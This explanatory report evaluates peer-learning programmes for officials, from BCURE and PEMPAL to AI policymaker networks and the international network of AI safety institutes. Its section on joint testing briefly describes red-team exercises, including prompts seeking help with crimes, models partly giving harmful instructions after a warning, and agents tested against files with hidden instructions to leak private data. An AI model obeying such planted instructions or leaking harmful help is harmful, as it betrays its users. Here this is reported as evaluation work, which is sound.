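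The team carried out a realist evaluation to explain for whom the programme worked, in what circumstances and why. Evaluators using this method begin with hypotheses that link a context, a mechanism and an outcome. The mechanism is the reason an activity such as a training course changes behaviour, not the activity itself. For AI incidents, one hypothesis might be that where a director reads fault reports every week (context), a short template saves staff time (mechanism), so they report more faults (outcome). The evaluators then look for cases that fit the hypothesis and cases that don't. If staff in another ministry ignore the same template, the evaluators might find that nobody there reads the reports, and they would revise the hypothesis.

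Vogel and Punton also judged how much BCURE had contributed to each change, compared with other causes such as training paid for by other donors. Their claim that a control group was impossible is convincing for a reform of cabinet procedure, because a country has only one cabinet, but less so for the project in Pakistan, which trained 1,780 civil servants. A lottery could probably have decided who took that course first, as in the trials with Ghanaian and Pakistani officials.

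### What helped officials use what they had learned

Three of the seven mechanisms in the evaluation are especially relevant to peer networks. The first is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task. Zimbabwe's youth ministry had recently set up a research unit, and training gave its officers the confidence to use evidence in their new roles. This worked because the course covered their daily work. In Pakistan, where civil servants with many different jobs took the same mandatory course, trainees often said they had no opportunity to use what they had learned.

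Reinforcement means giving people a reason to work in a new way, through rewards, reminders or requirements. Managers in Kenya encouraged staff to use more evidence by asking for it and recognising good work. Sierra Leone's government required ministries to consider evidence in their proposals to cabinet, and a new unit checked whether they carried out the decisions. Most trainees in Pakistan had no comparable incentive, and the training seems to have changed their behaviour much less.

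In accompaniment, an outside partner stays with an institution through a reform and adjusts its help as the work changes. In Bangladesh, BCURE helped officials apply new guidelines to policies they were drafting. The evaluators found strong evidence that this improved the officials' use of research. They found little evidence that other trainees had applied what they learned, although it was still early to judge. Accompaniment takes time and trust, and DFID's contracts made it harder by setting milestones in advance while the governments kept changing their staff and priorities.

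A peer network can provide only some of this. A foreign colleague who has handled an AI incident can make an official more confident about the next one, but cannot reward or instruct another ministry's staff, so reinforcement has to come from the official's own government. A peer can accompany an official if their two ministries work together closely, but would have to do so alongside a full-time job, whereas BCURE paid people to do this work.

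Another mechanism is facilitation, in which a tool makes a job easier, such as a dashboard that showed Pakistani officials how much tax each area collected. In showcasing, a good example creates demand, as when other South African ministries asked for their own version of a map of research on housing and settlements. In adoption, senior officials make a new tool or procedure standard. In the last mechanism, critical mass, enough people change how they work to influence their colleagues. Officials were more likely to make evidence part of their routine when several mechanisms operated at once.

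Vogel and Punton's figures on training show why the number of people trained is a poor measure of success.

| | People trained | Spending on training | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 45 | £204,975 | Knowledge, skills and behaviour |
| Zimbabwe | 49 | £96,200 | Knowledge, skills and behaviour |
| Bangladesh | 400 | £595,381 | Knowledge and skills, but too early to judge behaviour for most trainees |
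| Pakistan | 1,780 | £1,056,960 | Knowledge, skills and attitudes, but most trainees were unlikely to have a chance to apply them |

BCURE spent at least six times as much to train one person in Kenya as in Pakistan, but the Kenyan training may have been better value because more of the trainees changed how they worked. These figures are estimates, and the averages hide differences within countries. In Kenya, for example, BCURE spent more on training in the health ministry than in parliament, but the evaluators found less change in behaviour at the ministry.

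BCURE's team in Bangladesh set strict criteria to limit its course to officials who worked directly on policy, but these didn't always work in practice. Vogel and Punton note that managers are likely to have their own reasons for choosing whom to send. They also doubt that mixing ranks is the best way to win managers' support, since junior and senior staff need different skills and senior staff rarely have several days to spare. They suggest a separate half-day or one-day session to explain to senior staff why the work matters. A convenor of an AI network could hold a similar session for the directors who have to approve the ideas participants bring back.

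### Three levels of success

The evaluators describe the best results, in Sierra Leone, Bangladesh's cabinet division and Kenya's parliament, as significant progress towards change at scale. Sierra Leone achieved this by combining the new cabinet rules with training and support for the officials who had to follow them. In all three cases, senior officials set up procedures or incentives while technical staff learned the skills. But the findings are tentative, and Vogel and Punton see a real risk that the governments of Sierra Leone and Bangladesh will adopt the new procedures only on paper.

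The middle level consists of pockets of success, such as the research unit in Zimbabwe's youth ministry, which became better at its work although the rest of the government did not change with it. The lowest level consists of isolated changes, which occurred in all six projects. For example, Pakistan made training in the use of evidence part of its national civil service training, an achievement that was not connected to other reforms. Vogel and Punton warn that a course can lose what made it effective when a national institute takes it over, because the institute may shorten it, admit people who don't need it and drop the follow-up support.

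BCURE did best where an institution already wanted to use evidence, had a mandate to promote it and had something to gain. Vogel and Punton sensibly treat this as advice on where to work, but such institutions might also have improved without the programme. The evaluators looked for other explanations, but without a comparison group they could not say how much of the improvement BCURE had caused.

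### Trained officials rarely changed their colleagues

Many of BCURE's project designers assumed that if they trained enough officials, new habits would spread to everybody else. The evaluation found little sign of this. In the single-ministry projects, many trained officials in Kenya and Zimbabwe used evidence more, but Vogel and Punton found no sign in any of the ministries that BCURE had led untrained officers or managers to use it more routinely.

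This finding matters for any programme that expects a few participants to change a ministry. Two peer-trained officials who return to a department of 200 may do better work themselves without changing how their colleagues work. The results of the trial with Ghanaian traffic police were consistent with this.

The one exception, which was unplanned, came from Kenya, where health ministry officials adapted the BCURE course, found money from another funder and trained policymakers in the counties. Yet the evaluators found no evidence that the ministry's trainees had changed how their own colleagues or managers worked. This may be because the counties needed the skills for their new responsibilities under Kenya's 2010 constitution, while colleagues in the ministry already had their routines. The officials also ran a course for the counties, which takes much more effort than working differently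 and hoping that others will notice.

Vogel and Punton offer three reasons why learning didn't spread. Some trainees could not apply what they had learned, so their colleagues had nothing to copy. Some were too scattered across units to have much influence. Others worked in units with little power, or had managers whom the programme had not involved. The evaluators tentatively advise future programmes to teach participants how to train others, and to take several people from the same unit so they can support one another.

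The trial in Ghana's civil service, where only individual training had any effect, did not test the kind of group training that Vogel and Punton recommend. They advise that several selected people from one unit take the full course and then get further help, whereas the teams in Ghana had a single day of training with their whole division, superiors included.

The officials also had to learn different things. The Ghanaian officials planned how to solve problems in their own division, which one determined person may be able to start alone. A unit that wants to use research routinely needs several people who can find studies and judge their quality, and a manager who asks for research. Introducing a new procedure for AI incidents is more like getting a unit to use research, because the procedure works only if everyone on the rota follows it.

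The randomised trial in Ghana provides much stronger evidence of causation than BCURE, whose advice is mainly inferred from why scattered trainees had so little influence. BCURE had more success in small units than in large, dispersed ministries, which fits the advice, but those units often had a clear mandate too. The two studies also disagree on the more basic question of whether training individuals improves the places where they work. It did in Ghana, but in BCURE's ministries the effects mostly stopped with the trainees. The improvement in Ghana may have come only from the trainees' own work, or it may have spread to their colleagues.

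A fair test would give the same course to three people from each ministry, all from one unit in some ministries and from three different units in others. Until someone runs this test, convenors have a reasonable argument for inviting two or three officials from one AI unit, but no proof that it works better than inviting one official from each of several units.

### A budget network and a cyber fellowship

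The Public Expenditure Management Peer Assisted Learning network (PEMPAL) connects public finance officials in countries such as Hungary and Kyrgyzstan, with separate groups for budgeting, treasury work and internal audit. It holds large meetings, shares papers by experts and pays for officials to visit finance ministries abroad. Its members meet repeatedly over years, so it is a closer match for a network of AI officials than BCURE.

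Part of the evidence on PEMPAL comes from what the network calls success stories. Andrews and Manning describe one that used interviews with members, based on Etienne Wenger's work on communities of practice. Interviewers asked each member to name the most meaningful activity they had taken part in, something useful that came out of it, and how they had used it in their work. They also asked whether taking part had contributed to the success of the member's organisation. These questions are better than counting attendance, because a member who learned nothing would struggle to name something useful and explain how they had used it. But they all invite favourable answers, and none required members to name an activity that wasted their time or a lesson that their organisation rejected.

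Andrews and Manning's case studies include Edit Németh, who headed a Hungarian government department for internal financial control. She valued the lasting relationships she had formed through PEMPAL and another working group, which had helped her understand the scope of her job when she was new to it. Andrews and Manning think her organisation benefited, but most of the learning stayed with her. The best sign that learning spread beyond individual participants is that PEMPAL's Kyrgyz members set up the national network for local officials described earlier. Setting up the network showed initiative, but it isn't evidence that budgets improved.

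Budget officials can also apply what they learn sooner than AI officials can. A finance ministry prepares a budget every year, so an official who hears about a better method can try it within months and compare the result with the previous year's. A health ministry might go two years without a serious AI incident, and by then the official who learned how to handle one may have left.

The Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship is closer to AI in subject, since its fellows negotiated rules for a technology that is still changing. According to Cybil Portal's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship (WiC)*, the programme ran from October 2019 to July 2025 and drew diplomats from about 40 countries. Sponsoring governments helped women attend United Nations negotiations on cyber security and cybercrime, and arranged training around the sessions. The fellowship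 also tried to build a lasting network of current and former fellows.

No independent evaluation of the fellowship appears to exist, and the organisers' reports mostly describe events. The UN's training institute, UNITAR (2020), reported that 28 women attended a three-day course in February 2020. The UN's institute for disarmament research, UNIDIR (2025), reported that 40 women from 34 countries attended a four-day course in summer 2025. These numbers don't show how many women returned for a second or third round, so they can't establish whether participants stayed in contact.

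A proposal in the Cyber Policy Portal database makes a stronger claim, that the fellowship made gender parity possible for the first time in a process under the UN's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The proposal argues for expanding the programme, so its author had a reason to present it favourably. But the claim is plausible, because the fellowship paid for 30 to 35 women to attend a meeting in February 2020, and anyone with the attendance list could check the claim.

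Parity is a real result for a programme that set out to achieve equal representation, but it only shows who attended, not whether fellows negotiated better or their ministries gained any capacity. The proposal seeks more funding to "maintain" parity, which suggests that governments might not have paid for the women's travel themselves. GFCE, the forum that administers the fellowship, set as one long-term goal of its Australian-backed support that countries would develop their own capacity to take part in these talks. A simple test is whether the fellows' ministries keep sending them now that the programme has ended.

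Like many of the programmes that Andrews and Manning studied, the fellowship lists immediate and distant outcomes but leaves a gap between them. The immediate outcome is attendance at negotiations, and the distant one is an international framework for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. A few days of training can't be expected to produce such a framework, and if governments agreed on one, the training would be a less likely cause than many others. An AI fellowship would learn more from measuring intermediate outcomes, such as whether a fellow's delegation asked her to draft its position.

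### What people can tell an evaluator

Interviews are good for finding things that nobody thought to measure. An evaluator with a fixed list of expected results might never have asked about Kenya's counties. Interviewees can also give reasons for a failure, such as a manager's lack of interest, that a count of trained staff wouldn't show.

Participants' accounts are much less reliable on whether a programme caused a change. Vogel and Punton acknowledge a real risk that officials said what they thought the evaluators wanted to hear. Participants may also have sincerely believed that BCURE helped when something else mattered more. The team therefore aimed for at least 40% of final-round interviewees to be people who had neither taken part in the programme nor worked for it. The team also tried to check what people said against policy documents, but most officials could not share internal papers.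 Readers cannot check the findings against the detailed country reports, which are confidential.

Participants had reasons to be positive, so their negative reports deserve more weight than their positive ones. Those who wanted to please the funder could easily have said that their colleagues had changed too, so the lack of such evidence suggests that the changes didn't spread to colleagues. This isn't conclusive, because someone can use a colleague's template without knowing that it came from a course. BCURE was also short, with only two years of work in Bangladesh, and habits may take longer than that to spread.

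Surveys can also mislead because people who liked a programme are more likely to answer. Suppose 40 of 100 participants found a network useful, and 60% of them reply to a survey but only 20% of the others do. The organiser receives 24 favourable answers and 12 unfavourable ones, so two-thirds of the replies are positive even though most participants did not find the network useful. Vogel and Punton considered a large survey but decided against it because they expected few people to respond.

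How a network defines its members can have the same effect. Andrews and Manning cite a survey by an African network of researchers on transitional justice, in which everyone who considered themselves part of the network said it had helped them make contacts. People it hadn't helped may have stopped thinking of themselves as members.

The way participants describe a lesson often shows how far they have got in applying it. After Vietnamese officials studied social protection in India, a senior official praised India's use of information technology and said that "lessons could be applied" at home. The officials then held workshops to share what they had learned and agree on next steps. An evaluator could find out whether anyone had applied the lessons by returning two years later and asking to see any new record-keeping system.

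## Courses and peer networks for AI officials

Programmes that bring AI officials together are recent, and most public information about them comes from the organisations that run them. This information covers who met and what they discussed fairly well, but includes much less evidence of what changed afterwards.

### The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network

The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network grew out of a 2021 peer-learning programme for officials working on AI policy in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana. About 20 officials from these governments launched the network in Cape Town in March 2022 to keep comparing experience across borders, according to *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024). Indonesia joined in 2024. FAIR Forward, an AI project in the same seven countries, convened the network. Germany's development ministry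 (BMZ) funded the project, and the German government's development agency (GIZ) ran it.

The members met online and in person. After Cape Town, they gathered in Kigali in 2023, in Naivasha, Kenya, in October 2024, and in Delhi in February 2026. The Kigali gathering took place around a conference that BMZ Digital.Global's *A collective voice for responsible and open AI* describes. The four in-person gatherings were about 16 months apart on average. That is longer than the eleven-month limit for officials with high turnover in the invented game, so the network may have depended heavily on its online meetings.

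At the Naivasha meeting, members compared national AI strategies, rules for buying AI systems, guides for developers, and ways to assess whether a country is ready for AI. They also discussed whether regulation should start from principles, rights or risks. BMZ Digital.Global's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics* reports that 22 policymakers from seven countries attended, but its photo caption includes AI experts and FAIR Forward staff in the 22. Either way, the figure only measures attendance and doesn't show how many of the 22 had been in Cape Town.

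The playbook, dated February 2025, was the network's main joint product. It draws on interviews with policymakers and includes some of their failures. It recommends that AI policy follow each country's needs, be practical from the start, involve many groups and come with training for officials. All seven named authors worked for GIZ or the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. This sensibly spared busy officials the writing, but it makes the playbook weak evidence that members worked together.

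According to a footnote in the playbook, none of the countries had started to implement its AI policy as of June 2024. More than two years after the launch, members could tell each other how they had drafted a strategy but not whether it worked, which is the risk of peer learning in a field as new as AI.

At the Delhi meeting, representatives of seven countries held a closed workshop that led to a discussion paper on how countries can move from using AI to producing it. BMZ Digital.Global's *South-South Cooperation driving inclusive development at AI Impact Summit India* adds that regular exchange lets members follow one another's progress and refine their approach to regulation. That would count as learning, and possibly as transfer, but the article gives no example of a member changing a rule.

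### What the convenor learned

In *Lessons Learned*, published in July 2026, GIZ reports that it had planned to build the network in two years, but that the most meaningful exchanges came after three to five. It concludes that officials learn more from regular meetings of the same group than from one-off events, and that the longer in-person meetings were crucial for building trust.

This supports repeated engagement, but GIZ's main example is weaker than it looks. Indonesian and Indian policymakers did not hold an exchange until the programme's fifth year, which GIZ presents as a sign of how long peer learning takes. But Indonesia joined in 2024, so its officials had been members for about two years at most. The delay may reflect when Indonesia joined more than how slowly trust develops. GIZ also offers no comparison with a shorter programme. As the organiser, it has some interest in concluding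 that its work needs more time, although its admission that the original plan was wrong makes the lesson more believable.

In GIZ's experience, several countries took three to four years to write, discuss and adopt a national AI strategy, and could begin implementing it only afterwards. If one official in five changes jobs each year, as in the twelve-month example, about half of a network's original participants will still be in post after three years, and about 41% after four. An evaluator may therefore find no new policy at the end of a two-year programme, and by the time there is one, many participants may have left.

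Adoption also depended mostly on factors outside the technical work, such as an event that gave a government a reason to announce its strategy. In one country, implementation sped up after an election changed the government's priorities. So a strategy that appears a year after a workshop may have appeared then because of a summit or a new minister. GIZ adds that some governments want a strategy mainly to show that they are aware of technology. The number of strategies is therefore a poor measure of governance capacity.

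GIZ found better signs of capacity in the work governments did alongside their policies. One government worked out the cost of each action in its plan, which led to early discussions about budgets. In another country, a data protection office trained its staff while the policy was still in draft. A third country set up a new agency to carry out parts of its strategy. An evaluator could check all three in budgets and staff lists, but GIZ doesn't say that any of them came from peer learning.

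GIZ also advises convenors to build structures for continuous peer learning instead of writing technical courses, which soon go out of date. ChatGPT did not exist when the network began, so the organisers had to keep changing the programme. They recommend teaching general principles, such as how to regulate according to risk. This seems to conflict with the trial in Pakistani courts, where specific training did more than a general course, but the judges there were learning to use a tool they already had. Detailed knowledge of this year's models is less useful to an official whose strategy will take four years to adopt, though a health inspector who has to examine a faulty ranking system next month would probably still need the specific course.

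### Tracing Ghana's AI strategy

FAIR Forward supported national AI strategies in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, all members of the network. Counting these strategies as results of peer learning would be a mistake, as Ghana's shows.

*FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) lists Ghana among the countries where local partners "successfully concluded" work on a national strategy, and reports that FAIR Forward supported the communications ministry in drafting it. This is a problem for the peer-learning explanation, because GIZ was helping to write the strategy as well as running the network. GIZ's *Key actions of FAIR Forward with links to key information* (2026) names two GIZ employees as contacts for the strategy, and both are also among the contacts for the network. If an idea from Kigali reached the ministry in Accra, one of them may have brought it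 there.

The best evidence that a Ghanaian official learned from the network comes from the Delhi summit in February 2026. Maxwell Ababio, head of technology and ethics at Ghana's Data Protection Commission, spoke of collaborating with Rwanda through policy networks. He said India was part of "our network" and that "a lot have been learned", according to Lokmat Times' *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026*. He probably meant the Africa-Asia network, since all three countries belong to it. But he also said Ghana was still finalising its strategy, nearly four years after the network's launch.

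The evidence goes no further than one official's report of individual learning. Dubey and colleagues don't name any part of the strategy that Ghana took from another member. The learning could also have come from GIZ's training for Ababio's commission and for Ghana's parliamentarians. The strategy may be a real institutional change, particularly if it brings staff and money, but this record doesn't show how much of it Ghana owes to its peers.

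A smaller document might be easier to trace. Kenya produced a guide for AI practitioners in 2023, members discussed such guides in Naivasha in 2024, and Ghana later produced one with almost the same name. This order would make sense if the idea had spread between peers. But FAIR Forward supported both guides, so a German adviser could have suggested the second one without any Ghanaian official talking to a Kenyan. Early drafts and emails might show which happened, and so might asking the Ghanaian drafters who first showed them the Kenyan guide.

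### Shorter programmes

FAIR Forward also ran a three-month course on AI governance for 23 policymakers in Indonesia. It covered ethics and how to design policy for particular sectors, and participants also learned from foreign counterparts. Dubey and colleagues say the course led to an AI taskforce that has already helped draft policies. That would be an institutional change, so judging by the reported results, the short course achieved more than the four-year network.

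The claim may be true, but according to the project's report, nobody has independently verified its data. A government willing to send 23 people on a three-month course may already have been planning a taskforce. An evaluator could check whether the decision to create the taskforce came before the course, and how many of the 23 are members. The course trained 23 people in one country, while the network brought together about three from each. If a new practice needs several supporters in the same place, as the threshold model implies, the Indonesian participants were in a better position to introduce one than the network's members.

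The London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) ran still shorter programmes in 2026 with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). In Manila in February, participants worked on AI bills then before the Philippine Congress. In March, workshops at the Mexican Senate brought together Mexican officials and legislators with Colombian experts who had advised their government. Another set, at the British embassy in Brasília, was for officials and other specialists from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. Lectures were a starting point for discussing shared problems and possible joint work, according to LSE (2026).

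| | Africa-Asia network | Indonesian course | LSE programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | GIZ, for Germany's development ministry | GIZ and two partner organisations | LSE and the FCDO |
| Participants | About 20 officials from six countries at first, later from seven | 23 policymakers in one country | Officials, legislators and specialists, in three separate groups |
| Time | Online meetings and four gatherings in person, 2022–2026 | Three months | One programme in February 2026 and two sets of workshops in March |
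| Joint product | A playbook and a discussion paper | None reported | None reported |
| Contact afterwards | Continuing contact was the purpose | An AI taskforce | Participants looked for chances to work together |
| Most advanced result reported | Learning, according to one official | Institutional change, according to the organiser | Attendance |

The LSE timed its meetings well. Legislators considering a bill can use advice immediately, and the Brasília group included staff of the data protection authority that Brazil expects to make its main AI regulator. A convenor with only a few days should probably look for officials who have a decision to make soon. But the LSE's announcement doesn't give participant numbers or report any change in what officials knew or did. It came out in April, a month or two after the meetings, which was too soon to expect a new law. A follow-up now could check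 whether the Philippine bills changed, or whether the Brazilian regulators have since contacted anyone they met from Chile.

Online courses produce the largest numbers. FAIR Forward says it trained more than 256,000 people in AI, a figure that UNDP and BMZ's *2026 Implementation Snapshot* (2026) repeats. About 99% of them (254,127) were learners on 53 online courses, on topics ranging from coding to AI for policymakers. Dubey and colleagues say that these learners "benefited", which could mean anything from opening a course to passing it. The figure measures attendance at most and gives almost no information about officials.

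The results matrix in the same report also states that 52 of 70 decision-makers confirm that policies reflect data protection, ethical standards or similar concerns. This may be a target rather than a survey finding, because it appears among the project's indicators, alongside figures that read as targets. Even as a finding, it would only show what decision-makers thought about the content of the policies, not whether their governments could carry them out.

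### Whose agenda the programmes serve

These programmes can be criticised for exporting the convenor's agenda. BMZ's *FAIR Forward* describes the project as part of the German government's AI strategy and says it promotes conditions for "values-based AI". One indicator in the project's results matrix counts the countries whose national policy debate has taken up AI policy frameworks "built on European and international premises", such as transparency and data protection. If GIZ measured success this way, its staff had a reason to steer officials towards such a framework.

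The LSE says its programmes supported "international regulatory alignment". Similar rules abroad would make it easier for British companies to sell AI services there, so the FCDO may have had interests other than building its partners' capacity. Florian Ostmann, who co-led the programmes, says they responded directly to national and regional priorities. That is a fair description of the topics, since the Manila sessions dealt with the Philippines' own bills. But the LSE tailored the sessions together with FCDO officials who represent Britain in the host countries.

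GIZ recognises that officials and the public may see outside help with a national strategy as foreign influence, which can damage the policy's legitimacy and the donor's reputation. In one large African country, it therefore hired a contractor to run consultations and draft the strategy in close coordination with the ministry. GIZ says it acted only as a neutral facilitator and was open about its own values.

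Openness about values helps because officials can take them into account. The claim to neutrality is less convincing, because whoever hires the person writing the first draft has some influence over it. GIZ's advice to stay in the background could make that influence harder to notice. The Pakistani workshops on AI showed that a syllabus can also influence officials without pressuring them.

Still, turning down foreign help does not necessarily make a government's policy more independent. In one major AI strategy that GIZ describes, companies had organised lobbying and dedicated staff, while civil society groups lacked the money and expertise to take part fully, and the result favoured the companies. Nor does a German ministry's support for transparency and data protection make them foreign ideas. According to the playbook, countries had already agreed on global principles for AI ethics at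 UNESCO in 2021.

The objection is stronger when it concerns priorities. A ministry might care most about jobs or affordable computing power, but spend its few free days discussing ethics because a donor is paying for that meeting. A convenor can reduce this risk by letting members choose the topics and publishing who proposed each one. It could also invite a speaker who disagrees with the sponsor. If members never choose a topic the sponsor would rather avoid, the convenor should find out whether they feel free to.

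### Whether the network continues

FAIR Forward ran from 2019 to 2026, and in May 2026 its staff wrote that the project "closes this chapter". The Africa-Asia network's last recorded gathering was the Delhi meeting three months earlier, and its future is unclear. The German ministry says it remains committed to future work and joint learning, which is not a promise to fund the network. In the closing report, Dubey and colleagues do not include the network among the three they recommend "for the future".

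The members would have to take over a good deal of work. GIZ lists 14 employees as contacts for the network, which is a lot for a group that began with about 20 officials, although several of the employees also worked on other projects. Online calls would be cheap to continue, but somebody would have to arrange them. Flights between Africa and Asia would need funding from governments that are also trying to pay for their AI strategies.

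If GIZ is right that the most meaningful exchanges begin after three to five years, German funding ended just as the network was becoming useful. But if a member government now offers to host the next meeting and others pay their own way, that would be good evidence that officials value the network for their own reasons, which four sponsored meetings could not show.

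## Networks of AI institutes, supervisors and legislators

Officials in the Africa-Asia network had to set time aside to compare experiences, and a donor paid for much of it. Officials can also learn from one another while doing work their governments need anyway, such as testing an AI model, preparing to enforce a law or drafting a bill. Shared work leaves better records than a discussion, because anyone can compare two test scores or two drafts.

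### The network of government AI institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. Eleven jurisdictions have since taken a similar approach, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched a network of these institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India also has an institute but does not belong to the network.

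In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, the heads of the institutes committed to aligning their research, testing and guidance on AI safety. At a meeting in Canada in mid-2025, some members blocked a proposal to rename the network, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). That December, after further pressure led by the UK, the members agreed to drop "Safety" from the name and call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). The UK also took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

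The members cooperate on methods but have not agreed on a policy. The American institute intends to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. Testing is a promising subject for such a group because governments that disagree about regulation can still want their measurements to match.

### A pilot with three different scores

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they did it. The institutes mainly wanted to know whether all three would get the same result, so they used well-known public tests, at least two of which were probably too easy for the model. Their technical staff met every week and wrote down each choice they made.

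| | Primary-school maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The Singapore team's first maths score for the model was 6.5 percentage points below the American team's, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different software to pick out its final answer. A model is marked wrong if it reaches the limit before answering or if the software misses its correct answer.

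The model had not changed. Singapore's first score corresponded to about 101 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and its corrected score to 38, so roughly three-fifths of the apparent errors came from how the team ran the test. A health ministry that compared another country's test of a hospital AI system with its own could make the same mistake and switch off the better system.

The reading scores differed for another reason. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

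F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "April 2019" and the model writes "in April 2019", precision is 2/3 because two of the model's three words are right, and recall is 1 because it left nothing out. F1 is therefore 0.8, which would appear in the table as 80. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions, and the UK team gave no worked examples.

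The teams had measured different things, so debugging could not reconcile their scores. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, while the others may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The teams discussed registering their plans before future tests to settle what they would measure.

### From languages to agents

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and their next exercise relied on native speakers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The US is not listed as a participant.

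The members translated 699 English prompts into languages such as Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Many of the prompts asked for help with crimes or tried to trick the model. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated them in one language each. A third AI model graded the answers. Each institute then labelled the answers in one to three languages by hand to see whether people agreed with its grades.

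Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. Native speakers noticed things that a score would miss. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. Peers are supposed to contribute this kind of practical knowledge, and other members could use it immediately because they were all labelling answers to the same questions.

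*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-part test of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. For example, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Averaged across languages, the larger agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human labellers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language.

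Canada's team found that a high score can be misleading. When users made harmless requests, both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they also failed more often at using their tools. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who saw only the score might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

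The UK led the other part, which covered hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no additional successes.

Errors in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In the larger set of tasks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the testing environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The report also needed another check, because its analysis finds that more randomness in the answers hurt Model E, while its list of key findings names Model F.

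### What members changed afterwards

Members acted on several lessons from earlier exercises, though not on all of them.

| Problem | What members did next |
|---|---|
| The pilot used worked examples in English for every language | Native speakers translated or checked the prompts |
| People labelling answers could be swayed by seeing the AI grader's verdict | Singapore put the verdicts on a separate sheet in the agent exercise |
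| One AI grader gave only one point of comparison | The agent exercise used two |
| Single runs are hard to reproduce | The fraud and leak tests still used single runs, but the hacking tests used ten attempts |

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends scoring every model in the same way but adapting the prompts to the purpose of the test, the issue that divided the three teams on the reading test. It also recommends comparing AI graders with human judgement on a sample of answers. A new institute can use this advice without having attended the meetings.

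The guide is narrower than the exercises, covering existing automated tests of models but not tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Members planned to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Work on the members' questions has also continued between meetings. In February 2026 they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but the UK AI Security Institute reported that nobody had settled how to do so. By July the Singaporean institute had published a paper on that question.

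It is less clear whose methods are spreading. The guide builds on a NIST draft, and the American institute has pointed out that the network's early consensus reflects much of its own work. As with the securities regulators, outsiders cannot easily tell whether smaller members learned from their peers or followed a powerful one.

### Whether weaker members gained capacity

The exercises show cooperation among the institutes and some evidence of growing capacity. Kenya helped label answers in the language exercise. For the agent exercise, it wrote ten fraud tasks and their software tools, which requires more skill than labelling answers to somebody else's test, and helped analyse the hacking results.

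Many of the same people also came back. Of the 46 contributors whom Vij and colleagues list, 33 appear again among the 70 in the report by Seah and colleagues, including all four who appear to have worked for Kenya. This is better evidence of repeated engagement than most convenors provide, but the two exercises were too close together to show much about long-term turnover.

The way members divided the work limited what some of them could learn. In the pilot, three teams ran the same test separately and had to find out why their scores differed. In the later exercises, Singapore ran most of the language tests and sent out the results with a guide to labelling them. This removed a source of error but gave the other members less practice at running tests. Kenya, for example, could have become much better at writing and labelling tasks while still depending on Singapore to run a test.

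Some members did more than the plan required. France noticed that the AI grader had to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew, and wrote a simpler prompt. South Korea tested additional models of different sizes. These contributions show skill, but both institutes may have had it before they joined.

Australia is a possible example of institutional change. It contributed to the language exercise through researchers at CSIRO, its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). By July 2026 it had an AI Safety Institute, which worked on the guide, according to the department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Belonging to the network may have strengthened the case for a permanent body. However, the selection problem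 applies here too, because a government that joins a network of institutes has probably considered setting one up.

The pilot also suggests a way to find out what the weaker members can do. Each institute could test the same new model independently and submit its score before seeing the others'. If Kenya's initial scores came closer to the others' each year, and its staff could explain the remaining differences, that would be much stronger evidence of growing ability than another joint report with Kenya's name on it.

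### Supervisors preparing for the EU AI Act

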